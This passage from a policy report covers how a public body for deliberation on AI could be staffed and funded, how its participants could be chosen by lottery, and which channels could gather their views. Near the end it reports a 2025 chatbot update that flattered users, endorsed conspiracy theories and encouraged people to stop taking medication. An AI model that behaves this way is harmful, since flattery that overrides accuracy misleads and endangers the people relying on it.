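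The plan also depends on starting the assemblies about six months apart. Ireland ran its biodiversity assembly and one on Dublin's local government at the same time in 2022. If an AI body with ten specialists did this, its evidence editors would have to prepare two long briefings at once and would have little to do later in the year. If parliament urgently wanted an extra assembly, the director would have to postpone at least two online exercises to free enough staff time, and only the data analysts would have less to do.

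In its first year, the body could run one assembly and two online exercises, which would take 970 days of specialist work, or between four and five full-time jobs. Even so, it would need six specialists, because each kind of work needs its own specialist and AI needs two, so that they can hold opposing views. With a director and a manager for finance, contracts and records, the body could open with eight people.

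## Paying for the body without losing its independence

Pay for the permanent and temporary staff in that plan would make up a little over half of a national body's costs. Most of the rest would go on bringing participants together and paying them for their time. The founders need to estimate the total cost early, because a body that costs $4 million a year has far fewer possible funders than one that costs $200,000, and each funder of the more expensive body can ask for more in return.

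### What public exercises cost

The Collective Intelligence Project's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) puts an in-person deliberative poll at $1–2 million and a global assembly at more than $10 million. It describes the organisation's own first online pilot, with 1,200 participants in 68 countries, as 10 to 100 times cheaper. The pilot's price is unclear from this, because it would have cost $10,000 to $200,000 if the comparison is with the poll, but could have cost up to $1 million if it is with a $10 million assembly. The organisation promotes the cheaper method, so it has an interest in the comparison. People who answer forty questions online also get less from the experience than people who spend a weekend questioning experts.

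Earlier pilots of global assemblies had budgets of roughly $1 million, a tenth of the Collective Intelligence Project's figure. Meeting online greatly reduces costs. The 2021 Global Assembly on climate met online and paid for no flights or hotels.

National assemblies vary almost as much in cost. Climate Assembly UK, whose 108 members met over six weekends in 2020, cost about £520,000, or £800 per member per weekend. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate cost more than €5 million for 150 members and seven weekends, or around €5,000 per member per weekend. Some of the gap probably comes from what each budget includes, because a host's own staff may do a lot of unbudgeted work.

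Democracy X, a permanent Danish organisation that grew out of the Danish Board of Technology, spent about DKK 34.3 million in 2025 and had 41 employees, according to accounts collected by companydata.dk (2026). Its total spending, including projects, was roughly $125,000 per employee.

### A worked budget

The budget below pays for two citizens' assemblies and four online exercises a year, with the staff set out earlier. The prices are assumptions for a fairly rich country, and a founder should replace them with local quotes.

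| Item | Assumption | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | 14 people at $120,000, including pensions and payroll taxes | $1,680,000 |
| Temporary staff | 1,000 days at $500 | $500,000 |
| Pay for assembly members | 200 people for 8 days at $150 | $240,000 |
| Their travel, hotels and meals | 200 people for 4 weekends at $400 | $320,000 |
| Venues, interpreters and childcare | 8 weekends at $25,000 | $200,000 |
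| Invitations for the lotteries | 40,000 letters at $1.50 | $60,000 |
| Online participants and software | 4,000 people at $40, plus $10,000 per exercise | $200,000 |
| Outside evaluator | 180 days at $1,000 | $180,000 |
| Board and expert advisers | 9 board members for 10 days and 36 advisers for 3 days, at $500 | $99,000 |
| Office, computers, insurance and audit | $20,000 per permanent employee | $280,000 |
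| Reserve for reruns and overruns | What is left of $4 million | $241,000 |
| Total | | $4,000,000 |

On these assumptions, an assembly has a direct cost of $660,000 and an online exercise $95,000. With a share of the permanent costs included, an assembly costs about $1.2 million, which is within the Collective Intelligence Project's range for a deliberative poll. The reserve would pay for rerunning two online exercises but not an assembly.

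The permanent staff, office, board and advisers cost about $2.1 million, and the body must pay most of that even if it holds no exercises. If it lost a quarter of its income and kept its staff, it would have to cancel one assembly and all four online exercises, leaving a single assembly for the year. Everyone at the body would therefore know that a funder who provides 25% of the money could stop most of its public work by leaving.

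### Grants from parliament

A yearly public grant is the obvious way to pay for a public service, but it is easy to cut because the sums are small by government standards. The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science and technology, had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of about $22 million when Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Closing it saved roughly 1% of what Congress spent on its own operations. The office's governing board drew equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats from the two chambers, so it had about as much protection against party bias as a legislative office can have. But the Republicans had just won both chambers with a promise to cut spending, and they started with Congress itself. Some of them also remembered the office's critical reports on missile defence in the 1980s.

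The Danish Board of Technology seems to have lost its grant without having offended anyone. The grant was DKK 10.5 million (about $2 million) in 2011, according to the abolition bill published by Folketinget, the Danish parliament. It had hardly changed in cash terms since 1995, so inflation had been reducing its value. In November 2011 the government and the opposition parties agreed to end the grant when they divided the following year's research money, as the research minister, Østergaard, explained in *Skriftlig fremsættelse* (2012). An email from the Board (Teknologirådet in Danish) to its representatives described the closure as part of a search for DKK 300 million, and the grant was 3.5% of that.

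Members of parliament generally valued the Board's work, but they had been using it less. The *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, from EPTA, a European network of technology assessment bodies, attributes this to a decade in which Danish politics had become increasingly divided into two blocs. Parties that rarely worked together had less use for advice that both could accept, and they asked for far fewer hearings. An intermediate body on AI might face the same problem, since polarisation makes neutral advice valuable but also reduces the number of politicians who ask for it.

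The Board's staff continued as a foundation funded by paid projects. The minister ruled out a fixed state grant for it in a written answer to parliament, Østergaard's *L 79, endeligt svar på spørgsmål 3*, because closing the Board was meant to free money for research. The foundation expected a turnover of about DKK 9 million and planned rules to keep projects independent of their funders. It later merged with another participation organisation and took the name Democracy X in 2024, according to EPTA's *Denmark*.

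The foundation's revenue rose from DKK 10.6 million in 2013 to DKK 42.7 million in 2023, according to Companydata.dk, so losing the grant did not harm its turnover. But it made losses in both 2024 and 2025, and at the end of 2025 its equity (what it owned minus what it owed) was DKK 863,000, or about nine days' spending. It has also won a tender to supply management consultancy to Danish public bodies. The old grant paid for work on topics that the Board chose after a yearly call for ideas, whereas each project now needs a customer. An organisation with such small reserves can't easily refuse a client who wants a question worded more favourably.

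A public grant for an AI body should therefore run for longer than one budget. Parliament could set the amount in law for five years, raise it with inflation, and require a year's notice of any cut so that the body could finish the assemblies it had begun. Parliament should also set aside money for closing the body. The Danish Board received DKK 4 million, nearly two-fifths of a year's grant, to wind up its staff contracts and premises. For a body funded at $4 million a year, the same proportion would be about $1.5 million. A later parliament could still repeal the law, but it would have to vote on the body openly instead of dropping one line from a budget deal.

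### Private gifts to a public body

In 2011 Oregon made its Citizens' Initiative Review permanent and set up an 11-member public commission to run it, but left private donors to fund the commission. The Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 250 — Initiative and Referendum* sets out the rules. Six commissioners are former panellists, two are former moderators, and the governor appoints three on the advice of party leaders in the state senate. Each panel has 18 to 24 voters, who normally meet for three to five days and give both campaigns equal time unless a majority of the panel decides otherwise. They write statements of up to 250 words for and against the ballot measure, which the state prints in its official voters' pamphlet.

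By law, the commission may not accept money from political committees, from company or union treasuries, or from anyone it thinks might be passing on their money. When a donor's gifts exceed $100 in a year, the commission must publish the donor's name, address and the amount online within 14 days. Four months before each general election, the commission must decide whether it has enough money to do its job. If it does not have enough, the law forbids it to hold any reviews for that election.

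Despite these safeguards, the legislature never appropriated money for the commission. It first authorised the commission to spend $1 of donated money as a placeholder, then raised the limit to $115,000 for 2011–13, according to the Oregon Legislative Fiscal Office's *Citizens Initiative Review Commission* (2013). The office found that the commission relied on a nonprofit, Healthy Democracy, to raise its money. Healthy Democracy was also the main contractor for the reviews, so the commission depended financially on the organisation it was supposed to supervise. The office recommended abolishing the commission as a separate agency, partly because it expected supporters to carry on the work anyway.

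The donors looked respectable and fairly diverse. In *Funding the Oregon Citizens’ Initiative Review Commission*, Reitman (2013) named ten supporters of the 2012 reviews, mostly family trusts and foundations, and warned legislators that being listed did not imply a continuing commitment. One of the ten was Healthy Democracy's own fund, which Reitman ran. Democracy Fund Voice's *Citizens’ Initiative Review* records a 2015 grant of $250,000 to a related organisation, Healthy Democracy Action, which was more than twice the commission's spending limit for 2011–13.

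By 2017, private donations had become "an increasingly uncertain source of funding", according to *What is the Citizens Initiative Review Commission?* (Puthenpurayil, 2017). Organisers had shortened the reviews from five days to four and cut the panels from 24 people to about 20, which saved money and responded to panellists who found the process too long. The state held no review in 2018.

The review declined despite evidence that it worked. *Thoughts on the CIR From Afar*, by Gastil, a political scientist who studied the review for a decade, describes yearly experiments in which researchers randomly gave voters the panel's statement, an official summary of the measure or nothing. Those who read the panel's statement did best on a ten-question quiz, and often knew the answers to half the policy questions instead of a third. The Democracy Fund supported both this research and the 2012 reviews,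 but random assignment makes the result hard to dismiss because of the shared funder. Democracy Fund Voice also reports that 65% of readers said the statements helped them decide, which is weaker evidence because people may say this out of politeness.

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 755* (2019) was meant to rescue the commission by creating an endowment and letting the commission spend only the earnings, but it put no money into the fund. *Fiscal Impact of Proposed Legislation* (To, 2019) noted that nobody had identified a source of revenue and raised the concern that legislators would later face unrealistic requests. The bill never became law, and neither did a 2023 Oregon bill to eliminate the commission, which still exists on paper.

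In November 2026 the commission would have had nothing to review even if it had been fully funded. News From The States' *Are we letting Oregon’s initiative process become a playground for political weirdness* (2026) notes that no citizen initiative reached the state ballot, for the first time since 1966. An AI body that works only when one kind of event occurs would have the same trouble keeping its funders interested between events.

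Arizona's Clean Elections Commission paid for the state's 2016 review. The commission gets most of its income from a surcharge on fines, so it doesn't have to ask legislators for money each year.

### Company money in a trust

AI companies can easily afford an intermediate body, and it seems fair for them to pay for some of the public discussion their products make necessary. But their money can influence results even when nobody gives an order. A 2017 Cochrane review of drug and medical device studies found that those sponsored by manufacturers were about a third more likely than others to reach favourable conclusions. Participants in an assembly may be influenced less because they have no career to protect, but the people who choose the question and the witnesses do have careers to protect.

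Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known attempt to separate a technology company from the people it pays to judge it. The Board decides whether Meta was right to remove or keep particular posts. In 2019 the company, then called Facebook, committed $130 million to an irrevocable trust, so it can't take the money back. Trustees oversee the Board's budget, and they can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for ruling against Meta. However, Meta appoints the trustees. The company expected the first sum to last about six years, but added $150 million in July 2022.

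The trust has protected the Board's independence in individual rulings fairly well. The Board has overturned Meta in most of the cases it has decided, which members would be unlikely to do if they feared for their pay. But the trust protects only money that Meta has already handed over. Through 2025 no other company had become a major contributor, so the Board's long-term survival depended on whether Meta chose to pay again. The Board cut some of its staff in 2024. The funding also gave the Board little influence over Meta's largest decisions. When Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech in January 2025, the Board could only criticise the company afterwards for acting hastily.

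An AI body could use a similar trust on better terms. Several competing companies would pay in, and an outside party, such as a court or a research council, would appoint the trustees. The contract should also settle the next payment at least two years before the money runs out. Otherwise the body's most sensitive reports will come out while its funders are deciding whether to renew.

### Foundations and partnerships

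Most public-input work on AI depends on philanthropy. The Collective Intelligence Project thanked seven funders in its 2024 report: the Ford Foundation, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, Omidyar, One Project, the Future of Life Institute, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Google.org together with Google's Jigsaw team. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025) lists six funders and 16 individual donors, including five of the seven funders from 2024.

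The number of funders is healthy, but several have ties to AI companies, to campaigns about AI or to each other. Google.org is the charitable arm of a leading AI developer. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for much tighter control of AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money that comes mostly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also co-founded the Future of Life Institute and invested early in Anthropic. The funders therefore include interests on both sides of the argument about slowing AI down, which offers some protection. But counting them as six independent funders would be an overestimate, because Tallinn connects two of them. Neither list gives amounts, so a reader can't tell whether the largest funder provides a fifth of the income or four-fifths.

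The organisation lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft Research and Mistral AI separately, as partners. With Anthropic and the Indian company Karya, it is testing how well AI systems answer questions about Indian law, and the three have planned a similar project on farming. Its published policy is to take no money from commercial partnerships, but a partnership can still be worth a great deal. An AI company can offer early access to a model, free computing power or a promise that someone will use the results. Losing these could force a body to drop a project, just as losing a grant could. Its register of interests should therefore estimate the value of gifts in kind and list them beside the donations.

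The Citizens' Track on AI Governance, by contrast, still had no dedicated budget for its next steps in July 2026. On the website of Connected by Data, Davies described working on several partnership proposals and trying to keep them aligned. Each proposal has to suit a funder, so the steering that Tennison warned about can begin before the work starts. Davies also credits an AI coding agent with making it possible to produce the Track's website and case book within the available time and budget. Such tools can reduce the cost of websites and databases, but not the cost of hotels or participants' pay.

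Charging for services is a common way to depend less on foundations. DemocracyNext (2025) combines grants and donations with project funding and fees for research, training and advice. A client who pays also has at least some reason to read the result. Sciencewise relies on this when it shares a dialogue's cost with the public body that asked for it. But fees favour the concerns of ministries and companies, which can pay for an assembly, over those of people who cannot, such as people who have lost a benefit because of an algorithm.

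### A levy on AI companies

A law could oblige AI companies to pay for the body. If companies sold $10 billion worth of AI services a year in a country, raising $4 million would take 40 cents from every $1,000 of sales. Britain made a similar change for gambling in 2025, when a compulsory levy replaced betting companies' voluntary donations to research and treatment. The companies had chosen how much to give and to which organisations, and critics doubted the recipients' independence.

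A company that funds a body voluntarily can threaten to withdraw, which is its main advantage over the body. A levy removes that threat, but it could create a different bias if the payment were a percentage of sales. The body's income would then grow with the AI industry, and reporting that people wanted slower development could reduce its budget. Parliament can avoid this by fixing the total at $4 million and dividing it among the companies by market share, so that they would owe the same amount between them even if sales halved.

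The companies would probably object to funding their own critics, and smaller ones would ask for an exemption. A threshold would exempt the small companies, but it might leave three or four large ones paying nearly everything and claiming a seat on the board in return. Some of them will also present their payments as evidence of good behaviour. The larger danger is that finance ministries tend to treat special levies as general revenue after a few years, so the law should send the money straight to the body's account. A levy also would not work for an international body such as the Citizens' Track, which has no parliament to impose one.

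### A pooled fund that hides who paid

Funders could instead pay into a common pool, and a separate panel would pass the money to the body without saying whose it was. British advertising regulation works roughly like this. Advertisers pay a voluntary levy of 0.1% on the cost of advertising space, and separate organisations collect it. The Advertising Standards Authority doesn't know which companies contributed or how much, so its staff can't go easy on the generous ones.

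For an AI body, secrecy of this kind would conflict with the disclosure that Oregon requires. It would prevent staff from favouring donors, but outsiders would suspect that donors were influencing the work. The donors' names would also be hard to keep secret, because few foundations fund this work and most of them announce their grants. Disclosure matters more than secrecy for a body that has to convince people who distrust it.

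The fund could instead publish every donor and amount without letting donors choose topics or learn in advance which exercises their money would support. The body would send the panel a ranked list of questions with their costs and no funders' names. The panel would need members with no ties to donors. Some foundations would refuse to take part, since many have to show their trustees what a particular grant achieved.

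A pool also spreads the risk of a funder leaving. If eight funders contributed equally to a $4 million budget, losing one would cost the body $500,000, less than the direct cost of one assembly. This works only if the funders don't all leave together, and foundations often take up and drop the same causes at the same time.

### An endowment

An endowment is a sum that the body invests and never spends, living on part of the returns. If it draws 4% a year, the capital it needs is its yearly budget divided by 0.04:

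> $4 million ÷ 0.04 = $100 million

To keep up with inflation of 2.5%, the investments would have to earn about 6.5% a year after fees. That is possible over decades, though with many bad years. If markets cut the fund's value to $80 million, a 4% draw would yield $3.2 million, and the body would lose one assembly and one online exercise to the $800,000 shortfall. The usual remedy is to draw 4% of the fund's average value over three years. Here the average would be about $93 million and the draw $3.7 million, and the budget's reserve would almost cover the remaining shortfall.

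The Danish parliament also created the Danish National Research Foundation, whose history contrasts sharply with the Board of Technology's. Its endowment secures its independence, according to Nordmedia Network's *Danish National Research Foundation*. The foundation's act (English version, Danish National Research Foundation, 2014) allows it to award an average of DKK 400 million a year, adjusted for inflation, over ten-year periods, so it can give more in some years than in others. In 2022 its investments lost DKK 856 million, but its awards still rose slightly, to DKK 371 million, according to the foundation's *Årsrapport 2025* (2026). A body that relied on a yearly grant could not have ignored its funder losing that much.

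The same accounts show how an endowment can shrink. From 2021 to 2025 the foundation awarded DKK 2,085 million and earned DKK 955 million, so it spent more than twice its returns. Five years that include a crash are too few to call this a mistake, but an AI body that kept spending at that rate would eventually use up its capital.

Few donors would give $100 million to a body with no track record. That would cover its budget for 25 years even without earning any interest, and a donor could reasonably prefer to pay year by year and stop if the work was poor. Still, the industry could afford this amount. Meta's first payment to the Oversight Board, if invested with 4% withdrawn each year, would have produced $5.2 million a year indefinitely.

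A cheaper version would endow only the permanent costs of about $2.1 million a year, which takes a little over $50 million. Commissioners and grants would pay for the exercises. Losing a funder would mean fewer exercises that year rather than redundancies, and the staff who write questions and check evidence would never depend for their salaries on anyone with an interest in the answers. The endowment could also cover one assembly and one online exercise on topics that have no paying client, which would bring it to about $70 million.

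A serious objection to any endowment is that nobody can correct the body by cutting its funding. It could grow complacent or start campaigning and still pay its staff indefinitely. To guard against this, the founding deed could require an outside review every ten years and let a court transfer the capital to another organisation with the same purpose if two consecutive reviews found that the body had failed.

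### Checking a body's finances

Anyone assessing an existing body can learn a lot from its accounts and a few direct questions. The thresholds below are judgements, based partly on the worked budget.

| Question | Reassuring answer | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| What share of income comes from the largest funder, counting connected funders as one? | Under 25% | Over 50% |
| For how long has that funder committed itself? | At least three more years | Until the next budget |
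| Who can end the funding, and how quickly? | A legislature, by an open vote, with a year's notice | One minister, company or foundation, at once |
| Who chooses the topics the money pays for? | The body | Whoever pays |
| How long could the body run on its reserves? | Six months, enough to finish an assembly | A few weeks |
| What does it publish about its funders? | Names, amounts and gifts in kind | Names only, or nothing |
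| Does any contractor raise money for it? | No | Yes, and the contractor also runs its exercises |

The answers need to be read together. A body that gets all its money from parliament under a five-year law fails on the first question, but it is safer than one funded by five foundations that each renew their grants a year at a time. The Danish Board of Technology chose its own topics and had an excellent reputation, but its funding was never certain beyond the next finance act, a risk that its work alone would not have revealed.

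These questions measure how much pressure funders could apply, and a body can pass them all and still be biased because of its director's opinions. A new body will also fail some of them, since it usually starts with a single founder's money. It could agree with that founder on a timetable for reducing the founder's share of its funding, for instance from 100% in the first year to 50% in the third and 25% in the fifth. If the body misses a date, it should say so on the first page of every report until it has caught up.

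## Choosing participants and gathering their views

The body needs participants whose views can represent everyone's. Random selection from the whole population would make this easy if everyone invited took part, but most people decline. *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025) reports that across 343 exercises in an OECD database, the median share of invited people who agreed to take part was 4%. The share was below 11% in nine exercises out of ten.

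### From invitation to seat

Organisers therefore choose an assembly in two stages. They invite thousands of people at random, then draw the members from those who volunteer.

How organisers send invitations depends on the lists a country keeps. Britain and the United States have no population register, so organisers usually write to random addresses. In Germany each municipality holds its own register, so organisers have to pick the municipalities first. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) addresses this kind of problem. Every list misses some people, and Spada and Peixoto mention immigrants, homeless people and residents of informal settlements.

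In an invented example, half of a country's adults are graduates, and the body wants an assembly of ten. It invites 1,250 graduates and 1,250 non-graduates, of whom 80 and 20 volunteer. A plain lottery among the volunteers would select, on average, eight graduates and two non-graduates, so the body sets a quota of five each. A graduate in the pool now has a 1 in 16 chance of a seat, and a non-graduate has a 1 in 4 chance. These unequal chances cancel the difference in volunteering, because five of the 1,250 people invited from each group end up with a seat. This is why volunteers can't all have the same chance, as *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) points out.

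Real assemblies set simultaneous quotas for gender, age, education, region and sometimes opinions. Each quota is usually a narrow range, such as 19 to 21 women in an assembly of 40, and finding any group that meets them all is a hard computing problem. Older software filled the seats one by one, choosing at random among volunteers who seemed unlikely to break a quota later. It generally found a valid group but did not control each volunteer's chance of selection. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) tested one such program on data from ten assemblies. In the largest pool, 1,727 people had volunteered for 110 seats, an average chance of 6.4%, but the least likely volunteer to be chosen had a chance of 0.03% at most. People who belonged to several overrepresented groups fared worst.

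Their replacement, called LEXIMIN, works out the odds before it draws anybody:

1. It finds a few groups of volunteers that meet every quota.
2. It gives each group a probability, set so that the volunteer with the lowest chance of selection does as well as possible.
3. It looks for another valid group that would raise that lowest chance, adds it and recalculates, until no further group would help.
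4. It then does the same for the second-lowest chance, and so on upwards.
5. It draws one group at random, using the final probabilities.

In the pool of 1,727, the lowest chance of being selected rose from almost nothing to 2.6%. In each of the ten assemblies, the volunteer least likely to be selected had between 26% and 65% of the average chance.

Organisers can hold the final random draw in public. The organisers of a Michigan assembly converted the probabilities into a list of 1,000 groups, numbered 000 to 999, and drew the three digits with lottery machines. Each volunteer could look up how many of the groups included them. *Fair Sortition Made Transparent* (Flanigan et al., 2021) gives guarantees of how fair such a list can be. Sceptics would still have to check how the list was calculated, which they can do because the software is open source.

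LEXIMIN controls each person's odds of selection but not who gets picked together. de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) note in *Maximally Random Sortition* that it draws from relatively few possible groups, so some volunteers may nearly always appear together, or never. Many different lists of groups would give every individual the same odds, and which list LEXIMIN uses depends on details of the software. Their own method gives every group that meets the quotas an equal chance. This is equivalent to drawing names at random and redrawing until a group meets the quotas. Repeated redrawing would take far too long, but their program uses a shortcut that worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems. Individual chances are less equal than under LEXIMIN, though a second version lets organisers set those chances first and randomises everything else. The second version looks like the better choice for a body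 that has to convince suspicious outsiders, because it leaves organisers very little to choose except the quotas.

When members drop out, the body should draw replacements by the same lottery to avoid repeating Ireland's trouble with members recruited through personal contacts. A permanent body can also balance representation across several assemblies. A minority that makes up 1% of the population is due less than half a seat in an assembly of 40, but two seats across five such assemblies. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) proposes selecting successive panels to account for this.

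### What quotas cannot repair

The people who volunteer for an assembly can differ considerably from the population, as they did for Climate Assembly UK. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) reports that the organisers wrote to 30,000 households containing about 60,000 eligible people, of whom 1,715 (2.9%) volunteered for 110 seats. Highly educated, older, urban and male people volunteered more often than others. Quotas can correct all of these imbalances.

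The organisers also recorded how worried volunteers were about climate change. People who were "not at all concerned" were due 6.5 seats, but only four volunteered. At that rate, the organisers would have had to reach about 105,000 people to find seven such volunteers, all of whom would have been certain of a seat.

An assembly on AI could easily miss people who think AI is overhyped or none of their business. The body could ask volunteers whether they feel more concerned or more excited about AI, and set quotas to match a random-sample survey that asked the same question. It should publish those quotas only after registration closes, since a volunteer who knew which answer was scarce could give it to improve their chance of being selected.

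Even then, quotas balance only the traits that the organisers measure. Suppose that half of the 1,250 non-graduates in the example above are keen on AI and half are wary of it, and that the keen ones volunteer three times as often. The 20 non-graduate volunteers would be 15 keen people and five wary ones. Their five seats would go, on average, to about four keen people and one wary one. The assembly would match the population exactly on education but still over-represent people who are keen on AI.

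In Austria in 2024, the heiress Marlene Engelhorn set up a citizens' assembly to discuss wealth inequality and give away €25 million of her money. The organisers invited 10,000 people, chose 50 by lottery using the LEXIMIN algorithm, and paid them €1,200 a weekend, with childcare and interpreters provided. About 14% of those invited registered, several times the usual rate, and the final group closely matched the population in 35 categories. *The Good Council* (Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues, 2025) compared volunteers who had not won a seat with a sample of the general population. The volunteers were more politically engaged and more in favour of redistribution. On a scale from 0 to 1, their support for taxing wealth and inheritances averaged 0.93. Good pay and a very good lottery clearly didn't remove the bias, though the gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because only 305 unselected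 volunteers agreed to join the study and they were probably the keenest.

Personality is another trait that census tables don't cover. *Representative Personalities* (Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues, 2024) reports a different Austrian experiment, in which participants recruited with standard invitations were unrepresentative in how much control they believed they had over their lives. Making participation compulsory wouldn't fully solve the problem either. Spada and Peixoto point out that American juries still lean towards white, older and more educated people.

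Quotas are still worth keeping. Lisbon's assembly had none, and *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)* finds that its members more often held white-collar jobs and had more formal education than other residents. In a survey experiment with 1,308 people, reported in *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, even minor biases in a group's make-up led people to see it as less legitimate.

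Small size also limits how representative an assembly can be. The median exercise in the OECD database had 40 participants. If 60% of the population supports a policy, support in a random group of 40 will fall between 45% and 75% 19 times out of 20. A group that small also cannot include every kind of person, since five categories each of age, income, education and region, and two of gender, make 1,250 combinations. The body should therefore avoid calling an assembly "representative" without qualification. It could say "matched to the population on these six traits", and publish the members' starting opinions beside those of a random sample.

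### Three channels compared

A well-chosen group is useful only if the body uses a suitable method to gather its views. The main methods differ in how much participants learn, how long the exercise takes and how many people it reaches.

| Channel | Depth | Speed | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly or deliberative poll | A weekend or more of briefing, experts and discussion | About six months for an assembly | Usually 40 to 500 people, occasionally thousands online |
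| Online panel | A few dozen questions, some with scenarios to think through | Weeks | One or two thousand people per round, in dozens of countries |
| AI interviewer | A private conversation with follow-up questions, but no other participants | Days | Tens of thousands of people, mostly users of one product |

#### Deliberative polls paid for by companies

Meta has held several Community Forums on its products, most of them with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which uses deliberative polling. The lab has since worked with other companies and has run its own poll on AI legislation.

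| Date | Participants | Countries | Subject | Convened by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Nearly 6,500 | 32 | Bullying and harassment in virtual reality | Meta |
| October 2023 and October 2024 | 1,500 in total | 6 | AI chatbots, then AI agents | Meta |
| October 2025 | 202, plus 52 from Colorado | United States | Colorado's law on automated decisions | The Stanford lab |
| Late 2025 | 503 | United States and India | AI agents | Six companies and the lab |
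| Reported June 2026 | 319 | United States | AI wearables | Meta |

Siu, who helps run the lab, gives the total of 1,500. Landemore gives more than 1,000 for each of the two forums, so at least one count is wrong. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* explains that the second forum took place because the technology had moved from chatbots to agents, which can carry out more complex tasks.

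Siu says a recurring theme of the two forums was openness to many uses of chatbots, as long as people are properly informed. This describes participants' views but doesn't show how much discussion changed them. To measure that change, the lab needs a control group that answers both surveys without taking part. It recruited one for the forum on wearables, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026). If support for a rule rose from 40% to 52% among participants and from 40% to 44% in the control group, the forum would account for eight points of the participants' increase. The other four might come from the news or from answering the same question twice, so a body that looked only at the participants' figures would overstate the forum's effect by half.

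The sponsors' choice of subject matters more than the statistics. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2025) lists Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as the other companies involved. Participants considered where agents are most valuable to users and how to settle difficult trade-offs in product design. With six sponsors, it is harder for any one to promote its own product, but all of them have an interest in people accepting agents. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that its poll on Colorado's law started from proposals that legislators had written, so the poll could ask what companies should have to do. However, only 52 participants were from Colorado, so the margin of error for that state is about 14 points.

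The operator also tends to evaluate its own events. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on the first chatbot forum, and its contributors include Siu and the method's inventor, Fishkin. An intermediate body could use the same format but have somebody else write the question and evaluate the event.

#### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues are the main attempt to question people about AI worldwide at low cost. For the 2024 pilot, the project recruited 1,200 people in 68 countries through Prolific and asked them forty questions in eight languages. It used software from Remesh that gathers and sorts written answers from large groups. Some questions described a scenario, which the project found particularly good at helping people think through trade-offs.

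In the pilot, more than 75% said they would give up significant benefits, including advances in health, to stop any single actor from dominating AI. To judge a figure like that, a reader needs the margin of error. For an evenly split population and a simple random sample of n people, it is:

> 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ n)

With 1,200 participants, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to have shifted the 75% by much. But the average country had only 18 participants, which gives a margin of 23 points. An evenly split country could appear as 27% or 73% in favour. The pilot can therefore support claims about its participants as a whole, but not about individual countries such as Kenya.

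Comparisons between large regions are possible. The project reports differences of 15 points or more between the Global North and the Global South in views on preserving cultures. If each region had about 600 participants, chance alone would rarely produce a gap above 6 points.

In 2025 the project ran six rounds with over 10,000 people in more than 70 countries. Each round averaged roughly 1,700 people, or 24 per country, so the margin of error for an average country was still about 20 percentage points. Among the results the Collective Intelligence Project highlights, 58% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives, and 28% would let an AI system go against existing rules or the people in charge when its calculations favoured doing so.

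All these margins assume random samples, which the Dialogues don't have. Prolific's participants have signed up to answer surveys online for money. In a poor country they are likely to be younger, richer and better educated than their neighbours, and more used to computers. The project uses stratified sampling, which corrects the balance of age or gender but can't reach people who never go online. The 58% may therefore partly reflect who answered. The Dialogues cover an unusually large number of countries, and the project calls them the world's most representative system for understanding what the public expects of advanced AI, but a random sample in a single country is a better guide to that country.

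The project publishes its data for anyone to use, which is a strength. More than 500 people took part in a contest to build things with the data, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues Challenge*. The project's sixth round also covered AI agents, the subject of the industry forum, and the two organisations were collaborating. An intermediate body could go further and put identical questions to an online panel and a deliberative poll. If the answers matched, it could use the cheaper method next time.

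#### Anthropic's AI interviewer

In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users how they use AI and what they hope to use it for. Landemore reports that the interviews took a week and covered 159 countries and 70 languages. No team of human interviewers could do that. Unlike a questionnaire, an interviewer can also ask what somebody means by "safe", and people can raise topics the researchers hadn't thought of.

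With 81,000 people, the formula gives a margin of 0.3 points. That figure is correct but almost useless, because everyone interviewed already used Claude. The exercise left out people who prefer another chatbot, have given up on AI, refuse to use it or have no internet connection, as well as people who have lost work to AI without ever using it and Claude users who ignored the invitation. In 1936 an American magazine, the *Literary Digest*, received about 2.4 million replies to its election poll and predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose. He won 46 of the 48 states. The magazine had taken many of its names from telephone directories and car registrations, and Roosevelt's opponents were more likely to reply.

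The interviewer was also the company's own product. Some people may criticise a company less freely when its own model conducts the interview, and others may do so more eagerly. Finding out which requires a comparison. An intermediate body could make one by giving the same interview to a random sample of the public, half with a different company's AI interviewer and half with a person.

### Reports from users after release

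All three channels record opinion at one moment, usually about something participants have to imagine. People who already use a system know things about it that nobody thought to ask about. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained online that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) argue that the complaints worked partly by luck, because the fault affected almost everyone and made for funny posts. Accounts of people developing spiritual delusions through long conversations with ChatGPT appeared on Reddit around the same time but led to no comparable response.

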